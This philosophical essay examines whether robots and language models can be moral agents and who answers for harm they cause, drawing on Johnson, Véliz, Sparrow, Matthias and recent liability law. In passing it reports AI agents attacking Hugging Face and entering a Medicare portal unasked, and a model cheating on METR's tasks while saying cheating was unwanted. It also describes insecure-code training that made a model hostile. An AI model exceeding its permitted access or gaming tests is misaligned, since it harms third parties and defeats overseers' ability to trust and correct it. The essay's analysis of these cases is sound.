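Johnson explains the intending to act with an example of two men who have the same beliefs and desires. John and Jack both think that Mary is about to do something terrible, both want to stop her and both see a gun. John shoots her and Jack does not. Johnson says that John, unlike Jack, formed an intending to act, and that it came from John's freedom. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious.

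Johnson does not think computers are morally neutral. A landmine that kills a child years after a war has no mental states, but it differs from a falling rock because someone designed it to explode under pressure and a soldier buried it. She uses "intentionality" to mean the way an artifact is set to respond. When the mine explodes, the designer, the soldier and the mine all contribute to what happens. She applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. After a while, its designer and user may not know exactly how it works, but Johnson thinks this only shows that they took a risk.

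The landmine supports Johnson's case better than the learning program does, because the mine's designer chose its only response. The program's user wanted it to infect computers, but nobody chose its methods. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are further from the mine, because nobody had asked them to attack that company. Johnson could rightly say that OpenAI had taken a risk with them, but she also has to show that no one else acted, and the risk doesn't show that. Someone who hires a violent guard is responsible for taking that risk, but is not the only one responsible when the guard hits somebody.

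A defender of machine agency can reply that the origin of an intention doesn't settle whose it is. Kasparov's trainers taught him to want to win, but the wish was still his. Deep Blue's designers likewise gave it the aim of winning, but Deep Blue itself worked out that it had time to take the stray pawn safely. This reply needs an account of what makes an aim a system's own. On one plausible account, the system must use the aim to choose between plans, revise those plans when circumstances change and be able to weigh the aim against others. Deep Blue did some of these things, unlike a landmine.

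Johnson's case is weakest where it relies on freedom. A compatibilist would explain the difference between John and Jack by some other difference in their minds, such as Jack's greater fear of prison. If their minds did not differ at all before the choice, it would be hard to see why John deserved blame and Jack did not. Johnson also says that we cannot know whether an undetermined process in a computer is like the one in a human being. That is a reason for doubt, but she draws the much stronger conclusion that computers can never be moral agents.

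### Himma on consciousness

Himma does not object to artificial agents as such. He thinks that an agent could in principle be manufactured, but that a moral agent would have to be conscious:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong.
2. Both capacities presuppose consciousness.
3. Therefore, a machine that is not conscious is not a moral agent.

Himma divides knowledge of right and wrong into several abilities. A moral agent has to form concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible" and grasp basic principles, such as not intentionally harming people who have done nothing to warrant it. It must also notice which facts make a principle relevant, such as a loaded gun pointing at someone's head, and apply the principle correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to a person. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. A program could sort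 clear cases correctly, and Himma's list gives no reason to think it would have to feel anything to do this.

His main reason concerns accountability. He thinks it is irrational to praise or censure something that cannot feel pride or shame, however sophisticated its computations. That is plausible if the point of praise is to make someone feel proud, but people also blame someone to record that she did wrong, or to say that others may expect an apology from her. Semler (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Some kinds of praise would be out of place for an agent that could not feel happy, but it could still deserve credit for doing the right thing for the right reason.

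Himma's argument also depends on what he means by consciousness. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, memory and the control of action. When someone burns her hand, the pain she feels is phenomenal consciousness, while her ability to report the burn, remember it and avoid the stove involves access consciousness.

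Access consciousness seems necessary for moral agency. On the account that Bello and colleagues adopted, Parks, the sleepwalker who killed someone, lacked access to his own beliefs and values, so he could not check his conduct against them. We can excuse him without settling whether the episode felt like anything to him. If choice and moral knowledge presuppose only access, then Himma's argument does not rule out moral agency in a machine that reasons with all the information it has but feels nothing. Semler accepts that a moral agent must have access consciousness but denies that it must have phenomenal consciousness.

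### Véliz on feeling and moral reasons

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that moral agents must be able to feel. She imagines moral zombies, which behave exactly like human moral agents but have no experiences. A moral zombie gives to charity, breaks promises and apologises, but never feels pity or guilt. She thinks such creatures are conceivable but would not be moral agents, and that present algorithms resemble them in the tasks they take over from people.

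1. To act for a moral reason, a being must value something, such as another person's freedom from pain.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms and moral zombies feel nothing.
4. Therefore, they cannot act for moral reasons and are not moral agents.

Véliz gives the example of a zombie standing on someone's foot. The person says that it hurts, and the zombie moves. She doubts that the zombie moved for that reason, because it has never felt pain. She says the same about a robot that offers to carry heavy shopping. The shopper's aching arms would give a human a reason to help, but in the robot they only trigger an instruction. What its designers call its values are "items on a list", perhaps with a number for how much each counts.

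She thinks people must know what some pain is like, because they decide how to treat others partly by imagining how their acts would feel to those others. They do not need to have had every kind of pain, since a man can sympathise with a woman in labour. She thinks nothing can work out moral problems for itself without knowing what some pain is like, so she treats Moor's explicit and full ethical agents as one category.

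Véliz also argues that an unfeeling machine could follow only substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer who wants a robot not to cause suffering might tell it not to make people cry. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccination, but the rules would always miss some other case. This is a good objection to a robot that has only a rule about crying, but it is less clear that the robot would need feeling to do better. A nurse knows that she should vaccinate a crying child because she understands what measles does, and she could understand that without having had measles.

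Semler gives the most developed reply. An agent without feelings could still know that people in pain want it to stop, what causes pain, how it changes what people do, and that causing it is usually wrong. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. Semler thinks the rest is enough for the agent to know its obligations and fulfil them. Human beings often have to rely on this kind of knowledge too. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that a family are refugees. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can understand that it is wrong to make one suffer.

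These examples do not fully answer Véliz's point, because everyone in them can feel something and may understand why an octopus's pain matters by analogy with their own. Semler acknowledges this, and grants that it is partly speculative to claim a being could have moral understanding without any consciousness, since no known being does. But Semler questions how much a small amount of feeling contributes. Someone who has been sad for a week does not understand severe depression by picturing a worse week, and a depressed friend might reasonably be annoyed if she said that she did. If a little experience helps so little in understanding what other people feel, it is not obvious why having none would remove moral understanding altogether.

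I think the remaining disagreement is clearest when a patient asks a robot why it should care that she is in pain.

The robot can say that it helps the patient because pain is bad for her and she wants it to stop. Véliz would say that these words mean nothing to the robot. Semler would ask what else it needs to know, since it already helps her for that reason. Véliz has a strong case that the robot would miss something about pain, but a weaker case that it must grasp what it misses before we can blame it for knowingly leaving the patient in agony.

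In 2021 Véliz supported her view by claiming that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that people can only program it one way or another. But users of language models now change what the models do by typing considerations in ordinary language. For example, a model may drop a plan when someone points out that the plan would expose a patient's records. Véliz could answer that the text is just another input and that the model does not care about the patient, but the contrast between persuading and programming no longer settles whether an algorithm can be a moral agent.

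### Purves, Jenkins and Strawser on the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser discuss autonomous weapons. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), they found existing objections to these weapons too contingent because the objections focused on shortcomings that might be fixed. For example, a weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians might become acceptable once engineers improved its sensors. Purves and colleagues offered two objections that were meant to still apply after such improvements.

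One concerns moral judgement:

1. No set of rules that a person could write down captures everything that matters in a moral decision.
2. Machines can decide only by following such rules.
3. Therefore, machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Many moral philosophers would accept the opening premise, since even a simple rule against lying needs judgement about cases such as lying to keep a party a surprise or to mislead a murderer at the door. The premise about machines is doubtful. The weapons that Purves and colleagues had in mind were narrow systems that could not hold a conversation or diagnose an illness. A language model's designers write its training procedure, but not rules for each decision, and nobody could state the model's dispositions as a short moral code. As Semler says, if the difficulty is that morality does not fit into rules, it affects only one way of programming machines.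 It does not show that a machine could not learn judgement from examples, as children partly do.

Their other objection would apply even to a weapon that never hit the wrong target:

1. There is a serious moral objection to killing someone unless the killer acts for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires attitudes towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act or having it in mind.
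3. Machines cannot have these attitudes.
4. Therefore, there is a serious moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill.

Purves and colleagues support the opening premise with two imagined soldiers. A racist soldier joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity, but he obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets. A sociopathic soldier also obeys the laws, but moral reasons do not move him at all. They expect readers to be uneasy about sending either man to fight, although neither kills anyone he should not. On their view, an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it has no reasons of its own.

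The racist soldier shows that acting for bad reasons matters, but not that acting for no reasons is equally bad. A guided missile has no good intentions either, and that is not why people are uneasy about it. The sociopath is a closer match to the machine, but part of the unease about him may be fear of what he will do when nobody is watching, and a machine known to be reliable would not cause that fear. Purves and colleagues also accept an odd consequence of the objection, which is that it applies to a clever landmine that chooses its targets and spares civilians, but not to an ordinary landmine that blows up whoever steps on it. They reply that the objection can be outweighed, perhaps by the benefit of sparing civilians.

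Semler rejects the important premise for moral agency, that machines cannot have the attitudes that acting for a reason requires. Most philosophical accounts define a belief by how it represents the world or by what it does in a mind, and neither definition involves feeling. Someone can believe for years that Switzerland is a country without feeling anything about it. Many desires do not require feeling either. A teacher can want a pen to write on the whiteboard without longing for it. Semler thinks that if a machine believed that helping a stranger was right, wanted to do what was right, and helped because of these states, it would have acted for a moral reason.

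This reply works only if some machine really has such states, and Semler does not claim that any present machine does. Still, Purves and colleagues now need to say which part of believing or wanting is impossible for a machine. If they say it is the feeling that sometimes accompanies these states, their objection becomes a version of Véliz's.

### The psychopath and the unfeeling judge

The case of psychopaths seems to support Véliz's view that moral agency requires the capacity to feel. Many psychopaths are intelligent and can say what other people consider right and wrong, but they feel little guilt or sympathy. Véliz argues that they cannot appreciate moral reasons and so are not full moral agents. Her opponents might call psychopaths a counterexample, because they do feel pleasure and pain. She answers that the capacity to feel is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Moral emotions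 may also be needed, and nobody could have those without the capacity to feel. She adds that some psychopaths seem less sensitive to pain than other people, and that the less sensitive ones tend to be more callous.

Semler interprets psychopaths differently. They are often good at working out what others feel (cognitive empathy) but poor at sharing the feeling (affective empathy). They may understand morality perfectly well and not care to follow it, in which case they are moral agents who behave badly. Or they may fall short as agents because many of them are also bad at controlling themselves and planning. The evidence does not single out the lack of affective empathy as the cause. Even Purves and colleagues, who treat psychopaths as unable to appreciate moral reasons, note that the data also fit the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts and are not moved by them.

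Psychopaths lack both moral feeling and moral understanding, but a hypothetical judge could lack only the feeling. She has never felt pity, guilt or shame, but she is scrupulous. Before sentencing a burglar, she reads every report, learns that he is the only person looking after his disabled mother, and suspends his sentence for that reason. A year later she discovers that she misread the evidence against another man, and she asks the appeal court to correct her decision, although this will damage her career.

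Suppose the judge then takes a bribe and sends an innocent woman to prison. The judge seems to have no excuse. She knew that the woman was innocent and why that mattered, and she had refused bribes before for that reason. If people blame her, they are not treating moral emotion as necessary. She differs from the psychopath in that moral reasons regularly change what she does.

Véliz can answer that the judge is human and can presumably still feel a toothache, which may be the small amount of feeling that moral understanding needs. If we remove all her experiences, she becomes a moral zombie, and people's verdicts about zombies are much less reliable than their verdicts about judges. It is also unclear whether a judge without emotion could exist. Dennett cites research on people with brain damage suggesting that emotion helps people make practical decisions in real time. A person without it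 might be unable to decide anything, let alone be scrupulous. But that would be a fact about human brains. Deep Blue chose its moves quickly without fear, though only in chess.

The example of the judge therefore counts against the claim that a moral agent must have moral emotions, but leaves open whether it must be able to feel anything at all. The example also suggests that responsiveness to reasons explains our verdicts better than feeling does.

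### What it means to respond to reasons

Responsiveness to reasons is the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an act and to adjust conduct to them. Dennett had something like it in mind when he said that an agent that can think for itself must be capable of being "moved by reasons". Semler divides the moral version into three parts:

- Sensitivity: the agent notices the features of a situation that matter morally.
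- Recognition: it treats those features as counting for or against what it might do.
- Control: it can change its decision because of them, and would have decided differently if the reasons had been different.

Suppose a man can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would hurt nobody. He shows sensitivity if he notices that the bystander would be injured, and recognition if he counts the injury against the short way. He has control if he takes the longer way for that reason and would have taken the short way if the path had been clear. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who reads faces badly may know that pain matters but fail to notice it, and a psychopath may notice it and carry on.

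An agent that looked up every case in a very good rulebook could have all three parts and still not understand what it was doing. Semler therefore adds moral understanding, using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can infer from the reasons that the act is wrong, infer the reasons from the verdict, and make both inferences in similar cases.

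For example, a nurse tells a care robot not to read a patient's letters because the patient has not agreed to it. A robot that understands the reason should see that it must not listen to the patient's phone calls either, and that it may read a letter aloud when she asks. A robot that has only stored a rule about letters will get both cases wrong.

Showing that a machine responds to a moral reason is harder than showing that it behaves well, because a moral reason is usually accompanied by signs of it. Most patients in pain grimace, so a robot that helps people who grimace will seem to respond to pain until it meets a patient who is in pain but doesn't grimace, or who grimaces without being in pain. The table describes four invented patients.

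| Patient | In pain? | Grimacing? | Robot that follows grimaces | Robot that responds to pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has just had surgery | Yes | Yes | Helps | Helps |
| Has a broken leg and a paralysed face | Yes | No | Does nothing | Helps |
| Is rehearsing a part in a play | No | Yes | Brings medicine | Does nothing |
| Is resting comfortably | No | No | Does nothing | Does nothing |

The robots behave alike with the first and last patients, so we could not distinguish them by observing thousands of ordinary cases. Their behaviour differs only with the patient whose face is paralysed and the patient rehearsing her part.

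Like a nurse, the better robot has to rely on signs, such as the medical record. A critic could say that it therefore merely follows different signs. But a robot that responds to pain uses a sign only because of what it indicates, so if someone tells it that the record belongs to another patient, it should stop relying on the record and look for better evidence. A robot that keeps following a sign it has identified as misleading was responding to the sign all along rather than to pain.

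### Moral reasons and present language models

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements. It describes such judgements as the point where thought becomes practical. On that description, a correct answer to an ethical question is only part of a moral judgement, because the answer must also bear on what the machine does.

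Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including arguments about lying, promises and runaway trams. A model can therefore answer a question about why something is wrong by reproducing the kind of explanation people have written. Explaining in one's own words, one of the abilities on Hills's list, is strong evidence of understanding in a child but weak evidence in a language model. Applying a reason to an unfamiliar case is better evidence, provided that the case really is unfamiliar.

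In METR's tests, OpenAI's model o3 often cheated on research tasks, yet whenever METR asked, it answered that cheating was not what the user wanted. The model could identify the relevant consideration when asked, but that consideration did not reliably control what it did while working. In Semler's terms, it showed some sensitivity and perhaps recognition, but poor control.

That looks like the psychopath who knows the rules and ignores them, but the model could also be like a tired student who knows that copying is wrong and does not think about it during the exam. METR asked its question separately from the work, so the answers do not show that the model was considering the user's wishes when it cheated. The test also concerned what a user wanted, which is not always a moral matter. METR found no exploit in most of the runs, though perhaps only because the model did not find one worth using.

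A further experiment could show whether moral reasons affect a model's conduct. Suppose researchers give a model the same programming task 100 times as a harmless exercise, and it cheats 30 times. They then repeat the test, telling the model that the finished program will control pumps that deliver drugs to patients, but adding no instruction about cheating. If it still cheats about 30 times, the danger to patients is not affecting its conduct, whereas a drop to 5 would suggest that something about the danger is. The researchers would then have to check that the word "patients" alone had not caused the drop, for instance by mentioning patients in a task where cheating could not hurt them. If the model cheated 30 times in that task, that would be fairly good evidence that it had been responding to the harm.

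Betley and colleagues' experiment on insecure code bears on a different part of the question. Training on code with undisclosed flaws led GPT-4o to give hostile answers to unrelated questions, but not when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. The request is morally relevant because it makes supplying flawed code a favour rather than a betrayal. The training evidently affected the network differently in the two cases, so the network must have been sensitive to some difference between them.

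That is evidence of sensitivity, but not of understanding. Repeated adjustments to the model's weights changed its dispositions; it did not consider the examples and decide to become hostile. It may have learned a link between unrequested harm and a certain kind of character in human writing without grasping why the harm was wrong. A person who understood why it is wrong to slip a flaw into someone's code would not normally start recommending that machines enslave humanity, even after slipping in thousands of flaws.

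Better results on tests like these would matter to Dennett and Semler, who both define the capacities they care about by what those capacities do. Such results would not persuade Himma or Véliz, because a model that felt pain and a model that felt nothing could give the same answers and cheat at the same rate. A model can also learn from human writing to say that it feels sorry as easily as it can learn to say that cheating is wrong.

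## What it would mean to hold a robot responsible

If a care robot left a patient in agony and then said that it was sorry, her family might want to blame it, see someone punish it, hear why it did what it did, or receive compensation. People call all of these "holding someone responsible", but they ask different things of the robot:

- Blame is judging that someone did wrong, and usually resenting it or telling them so.
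- Punishment is deliberately imposing something unpleasant on someone because they did wrong.
- A demand for explanation asks someone to give their reasons and defend them.
- Legal liability is a duty, which a court can enforce, to pay for a harm or put it right.

Liability, blame and punishment often occur separately. A company that sells a faulty kettle may owe money to a customer with a burnt hand, even if nobody at the company was careless. A friend who forgets a promise deserves some blame, but nobody would punish her.

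Liability is the kind of responsibility that requires the least of a machine. Robots have no money today, but a legislature could require each robot to have its own insurance fund and let courts order payments from it. A robot would not need a mind to be liable in this way, just as a company doesn't.

A machine could meet part of a demand for explanation. A language model will produce reasons on request, though it may make them up after the fact. Suppose the robot says it held back the drug because the records showed a recent dose. Engineers could rerun its decision with that dose deleted from the records, and if the robot still held back the drug, its explanation was false. The family would also expect the robot to defend its reason or admit that it was a bad one, which requires some grasp of what counts as a good reason.

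Blame and punishment are harder. Philosophers first took up the problem because machines much simpler than a care robot seemed to leave nobody to blame.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and it seems unfair to blame any person. The term comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have alternatives to choose from.

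The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn while they work do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's average waiting time will approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. In another example, a robotic pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it gallops into a small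 child.

His argument can be set out as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those things.

Matthias doubts that society will give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same jobs. He concludes that law and moral practice must find a new way to deal with the gap.

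The second premise is doubtful in many of these cases, because people can control a risk without predicting the exact failure. Even if the makers of the robotic pet did not foresee the gallop, anyone who sells a machine that keeps changing how it moves around small children can foresee a collision and limit the machine's speed. Matthias's point that learning machines must make errors makes a collision easier to foresee. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate matter.

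A gap in responsibility remains when the makers took every reasonable precaution and warned the buyers. Society already accepts some accidents of this kind. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is to blame and the public bears the cost. Matthias worries that such cases will become common as machines take over more work.

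Blaming the machine would not close the responsibility gap in his examples. The lift has no apparent intention to do good or harm, so it fails both Sullins's and Bringsjord's tests for moral agency.

### Sparrow on punishing a machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no targeting error and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

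Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can take responsibility for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when no one can take responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He considers three candidates for who might be responsible and rejects each one.

The programmers may have warned the buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. The more autonomous it is, the more its choices reflect its own experience, and Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. It seems more reasonable to blame the commanding officer, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, rather than just missing them as an inaccurate gun would,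 the officer is being blamed for a decision he did not control.

That leaves the aircraft itself, and here Sparrow's argument is about punishment:

1. Something can be morally responsible only if it makes sense to punish or reward it.
2. It makes sense to punish something only if it can suffer in a way that moves other people.
3. No machine in the foreseeable future will be able to suffer in this way.
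4. Therefore, no machine in the foreseeable future can be morally responsible.

People could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but Sparrow doubts that any of this would be punishment. For it to be punishment, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it something if we later found out it was innocent. Few people would feel this about a machine that someone had failed to oil. If a robot did suffer like a human being, its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place. Zárdai (2023) presents a similar dilemma in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*. A weapon without human-like capacities is not fit for punishment, and it would be cruel to create one with those capacities only to send it to war.

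Sparrow compares robot weapons to child soldiers. Children can make decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but children do not understand enough to be responsible for killing. He expects that robots will long remain too independent for their commanders to answer for them, but not developed enough to answer for themselves.

The comparison also exposes a weakness in his argument. Most people would blame a commander more for sending a child to kill, even though the child might do something he did not expect. Someone who hires a killer is guilty of the murder without controlling the shot, which contradicts Sparrow's assumption that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that it might bomb prisoners can therefore be to blame even if the weapon made the choice. Sparrow's argument is stronger where the officer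 had good reason to trust the weapon.

Other philosophers reject his demand that someone must answer for every wrongful killing. According to The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would allow autonomous weapons if the weapons put non-combatants at less risk than a human army would and kept that risk as low as technology allows. Engineers can reasonably design a bridge to survive the worst storm in 500 years, and if a worse storm destroys it, there may be nobody to blame.

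The Gradient essay objects that an army could meet the same two conditions by training its human soldiers better. If one of those soldiers then murdered prisoners, people would still ask whether she deserved punishment. But this objection depends on the robot resembling the soldier more than the bridge, which Bringsjord denies.

### Robots that respond to criticism

Sparrow's second premise, that punishment requires suffering, may be too strong. Schmitz and Bryson point out that public offices need their staff to respond reliably to penalties. People do so partly because they can suffer, since they fear prison and value their limited time, but a machine might respond to penalties for some other reason.

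The Gradient essay develops this possibility. A robot that works among people will make mistakes, and it cannot rely on fixed rules to correct them, so engineers will have reason to make it learn from criticism. The essay gives the name "machine guilt" to an internal state with three parts:

- a way of representing that the robot did something wrong;
- a way of representing how serious the wrong was;
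- a mechanism by which these make the robot revise its view of which acts are acceptable.

Blame can mark an act as wrong and get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it, and the essay argues that blame could do both with such a robot, even though the robot would feel no pain. The essay concludes that the robot would be morally responsible within the area it was trained for, such as telling soldiers from civilians. Disabling or destroying the robot could then be an appropriate way to express condemnation. Since this would not harm the robot as prison harms a person, the essay calls it "punishment*", with an asterisk.

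Whether it makes sense to hold a robot responsible depends largely on how it learns from criticism. Menace, the matchbox machine, loses a bead after each bad game and plays better next time, but nobody blames it for playing badly. Suppose a nurse tells a care robot that it was cruel to leave a deaf patient waiting just because she had not called out. If the robot only raises a stored priority for that patient, the nurse has adjusted it, much as an engineer might. If it works out that it should also check on patients who cannot speak or are too frightened to ask, it has responded to the nurse's reason. Blaming the robot would then serve a purpose that repairing it does not, although philosophers who think moral agents must be conscious would still say that it did not deserve the blame.

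The case for punishing the robot is weaker. If criticism has already changed its conduct, disabling it teaches it nothing more. Engineers could correct other robots of the same model with an update, without punishing one to deter the rest. The essay itself allows that designers might build robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they did wrong, and so never need punishment.

Destroying the robot might still show a victim's family that the death mattered, but it might equally look like a token gesture by a company that could replace the machine within a week. Demanding an explanation or compensation would give the family more.

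### Experiments on blaming robots

The philosopher John Danaher, whose work The Gradient essay discusses, predicts that people will not want to punish robots because robots will not seem to deserve it. But people want to punish someone after a serious wrong, so he fears that they will pick a scapegoat, such as an innocent programmer.

Research on blame gives some reason to doubt the prediction. In Andrew Monroe's research, the features that made a choice seem free also predicted blame. Bello and colleagues infer that many people make these judgements without considering souls or whether determinism is false. People who had never thought about free will could therefore blame a robot that seemed to choose.

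A 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and others, described in The Gradient essay, tested this with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Each participant took a short tour with the robot, talked to it, and then played a game that required finding seven objects. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to find more than seven, but Robovie insisted that the participant had found only five and had lost. Many participants became annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65 per cent said Robovie was accountable to some degree. None said this of a vending machine, while most considered a human fully accountable.

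However, the experimenters were controlling Robovie from out of sight, and 71 per cent of the participants believed that it was operating by itself. By Sullins's standard it was a telerobot, so any blame should have gone to the people controlling it. The experiment shows that people may blame a robot because of its manner, and that they can be wrong to do so. It concerned a small injustice in a game, and people might judge a death differently.

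Other studies that the essay cites suggest that people tend to judge minds by two things, the ability to think and act and the ability to feel. They usually credit robots with more of the first than the second, and whether they think something deserves punishment depends mostly on the first. If so, the public may be willing to blame robots. The danger would then be the opposite of the one Danaher describes, because people satisfied with blaming the robot might stop asking about the company that built it.

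### Whether robot agency lets people off

The roboticist Ronald Arkin objected to Sullins on practical grounds, complaining in 2007 that treating robots as moral agents "unnecessarily complicates the issue of responsibility assignment for immoral actions". He meant his own design for a military robot to make responsibility easier to assign. According to the abstract of his report, quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics*, the design includes a mechanism that identifies the operators and advises them of their ultimate responsibility for deploying the robot. Arkin and his colleagues later gave robot software a simple version of guilt, which changes how it responds on the battlefield. Engineers can thus build a robot that reacts to its errors without treating it as a moral agent.

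In *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Keith Miller raise a related worry. They object to Floridi and Sanders's use of levels of abstraction because some levels hide the people who make and run a computer system. They want descriptions of such systems to keep the connection to those people. Miller also led an effort to write rules for this purpose. As *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* explains, the people who design, develop and deploy a computing system share responsibility for it under these rules. They must also consider the social setting in which it will operate.

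Companies sometimes try to use a machine as an excuse. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger booking flights after a death in his family that he could buy tickets and claim a reduced fare later. The Canadian tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay.

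Neither Arkin's objection nor Johnson and Miller's shows that robots cannot be moral agents. The claim that a robot is a moral agent could be true even if it were inconvenient or helped someone make a bad excuse. Holding a robot responsible also need not make anyone else less responsible, as the case of the hired killer and his employer shows.

For now, Sullins mostly concedes Arkin's practical point. He would treat robots in police work and war like guard dogs. The most important moral decision is to own and operate one, so most of the praise or blame goes to the owners and operators. But he wants people to watch how the machines develop and to grant them moral standing as soon as they deserve it.

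This reply concedes nearly all of Arkin's point. When a guard dog mauls a visitor, people ask why the gate was open and whether the dog had bitten anyone before. They may muzzle the dog or put it down, but usually to prevent another attack, not because they think it is guilty. If the comparison holds, today's robots bear little or no blame, and Arkin and Sullins disagree only about later ones. However, the comparison leaves out the manufacturer. A dog's owner can learn its temperament by living with it, but a robot's owner depends on what the company discloses, and an overnight update may change how the robot behaves.

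### Humans and robots as a joint agent

A group can sometimes bear responsibility that is hard to assign to any one member. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) explain in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* why this does not easily solve the problem of learning machines. If no single person understands and controls what an algorithm does, adding more people may not produce a group that understands and controls it.

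According to Hakli and Mäkelä, Christian Neuhäuser suggested in 2015 that people and robots working together can form a hybrid agent that meets the conditions for moral agency. For example, a nurse who understands why pain matters may have no time to read forty patients' records, while a robot may have read them all without that understanding. Together they have what is needed to decide well. In Neuhäuser's view, the robot carries some of the responsibility as a fairly independent part of the team.

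Hakli and Mäkelä reject this. They had already argued that engineering deprives a robot of the autonomy that responsibility requires, and they add that a robot that cannot be a moral agent cannot be partly responsible either. This seems right about the robot's own share, since only something that can be blamed can have a share of the blame.

Even if a robot cannot be responsible, a team of humans and robots (a hybrid agent) might be responsible as a whole. A company, for example, might be to blame for a bad decision even though the computers that helped produce it are not. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore also argue directly against the view that hybrid agents can be responsible.

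The proposal also has a practical problem. If the hospital blames the team of nurse and robot for an overdose, only the nurse can lose her job or feel guilty. Unless the hospital examines what she could have known and prevented, she may end up taking the robot's share of the blame as well as her own.

### How the law answers

Lawmakers have mostly avoided asking whether a machine is an agent and have instead asked which person or company should pay. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

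The injured person still has to prove the case, and the defendant may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and whether somebody else was at fault. Under the law, the manufacturer of Matthias's lift could not defend itself by saying that the lift had acted by itself, but it could still say that nobody could have foreseen the long wait, which is the excuse Matthias's argument depends on.

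The European Union's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, goes further in some respects. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

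Under these rules, the parents of a child injured by a galloping robotic pet would have to show that the pet was less safe than people are entitled to expect, but not that the manufacturer should have expected it to gallop. The manufacturer might still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may exclude that defence. The executive on the 34th floor would get nothing under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

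A company may also have to explain an act that it did not order. OpenAI answered questions from an Australian inquiry into one of its agents' access to a Medicare portal, though it had not told the agent to enter the portal. An inquiry has good reason to question the company whatever the agent's moral status, because the company can disclose how it trained the agent and what access the agent had, and it can change both. The same was true after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Questioning the agent might add useful evidence, but the agent could not promise on the company's behalf that the next model would behave differently.

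None of these rules settles whether a machine is a moral agent, because liability is meant to compensate injured people and give companies a reason to take care. An employer often has to pay for harm that an employee does at work, even though the employee is a moral agent and may be the only one who did wrong. Similarly, the law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect even if it wasn't careless, and that doesn't show that the machine was innocent.

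The law can also be wrong about moral status. In the American slave states, the law treated enslaved people as property for most purposes but tried and punished them for crimes. Neither rule made them less than full moral agents and patients. If a legislature gave robots legal personality, or refused to, it would still need moral reasons for the decision.

Bringsjord and Sullins could therefore both support California's law. Bringsjord would say that the robot did only what people had programmed it to do, so a company that blames the robot is blaming its own work. Sullins could agree that the company should pay and still think that a sufficiently capable robot had done wrong, just as a patient can sue a hospital and still think that the nurse was guilty.
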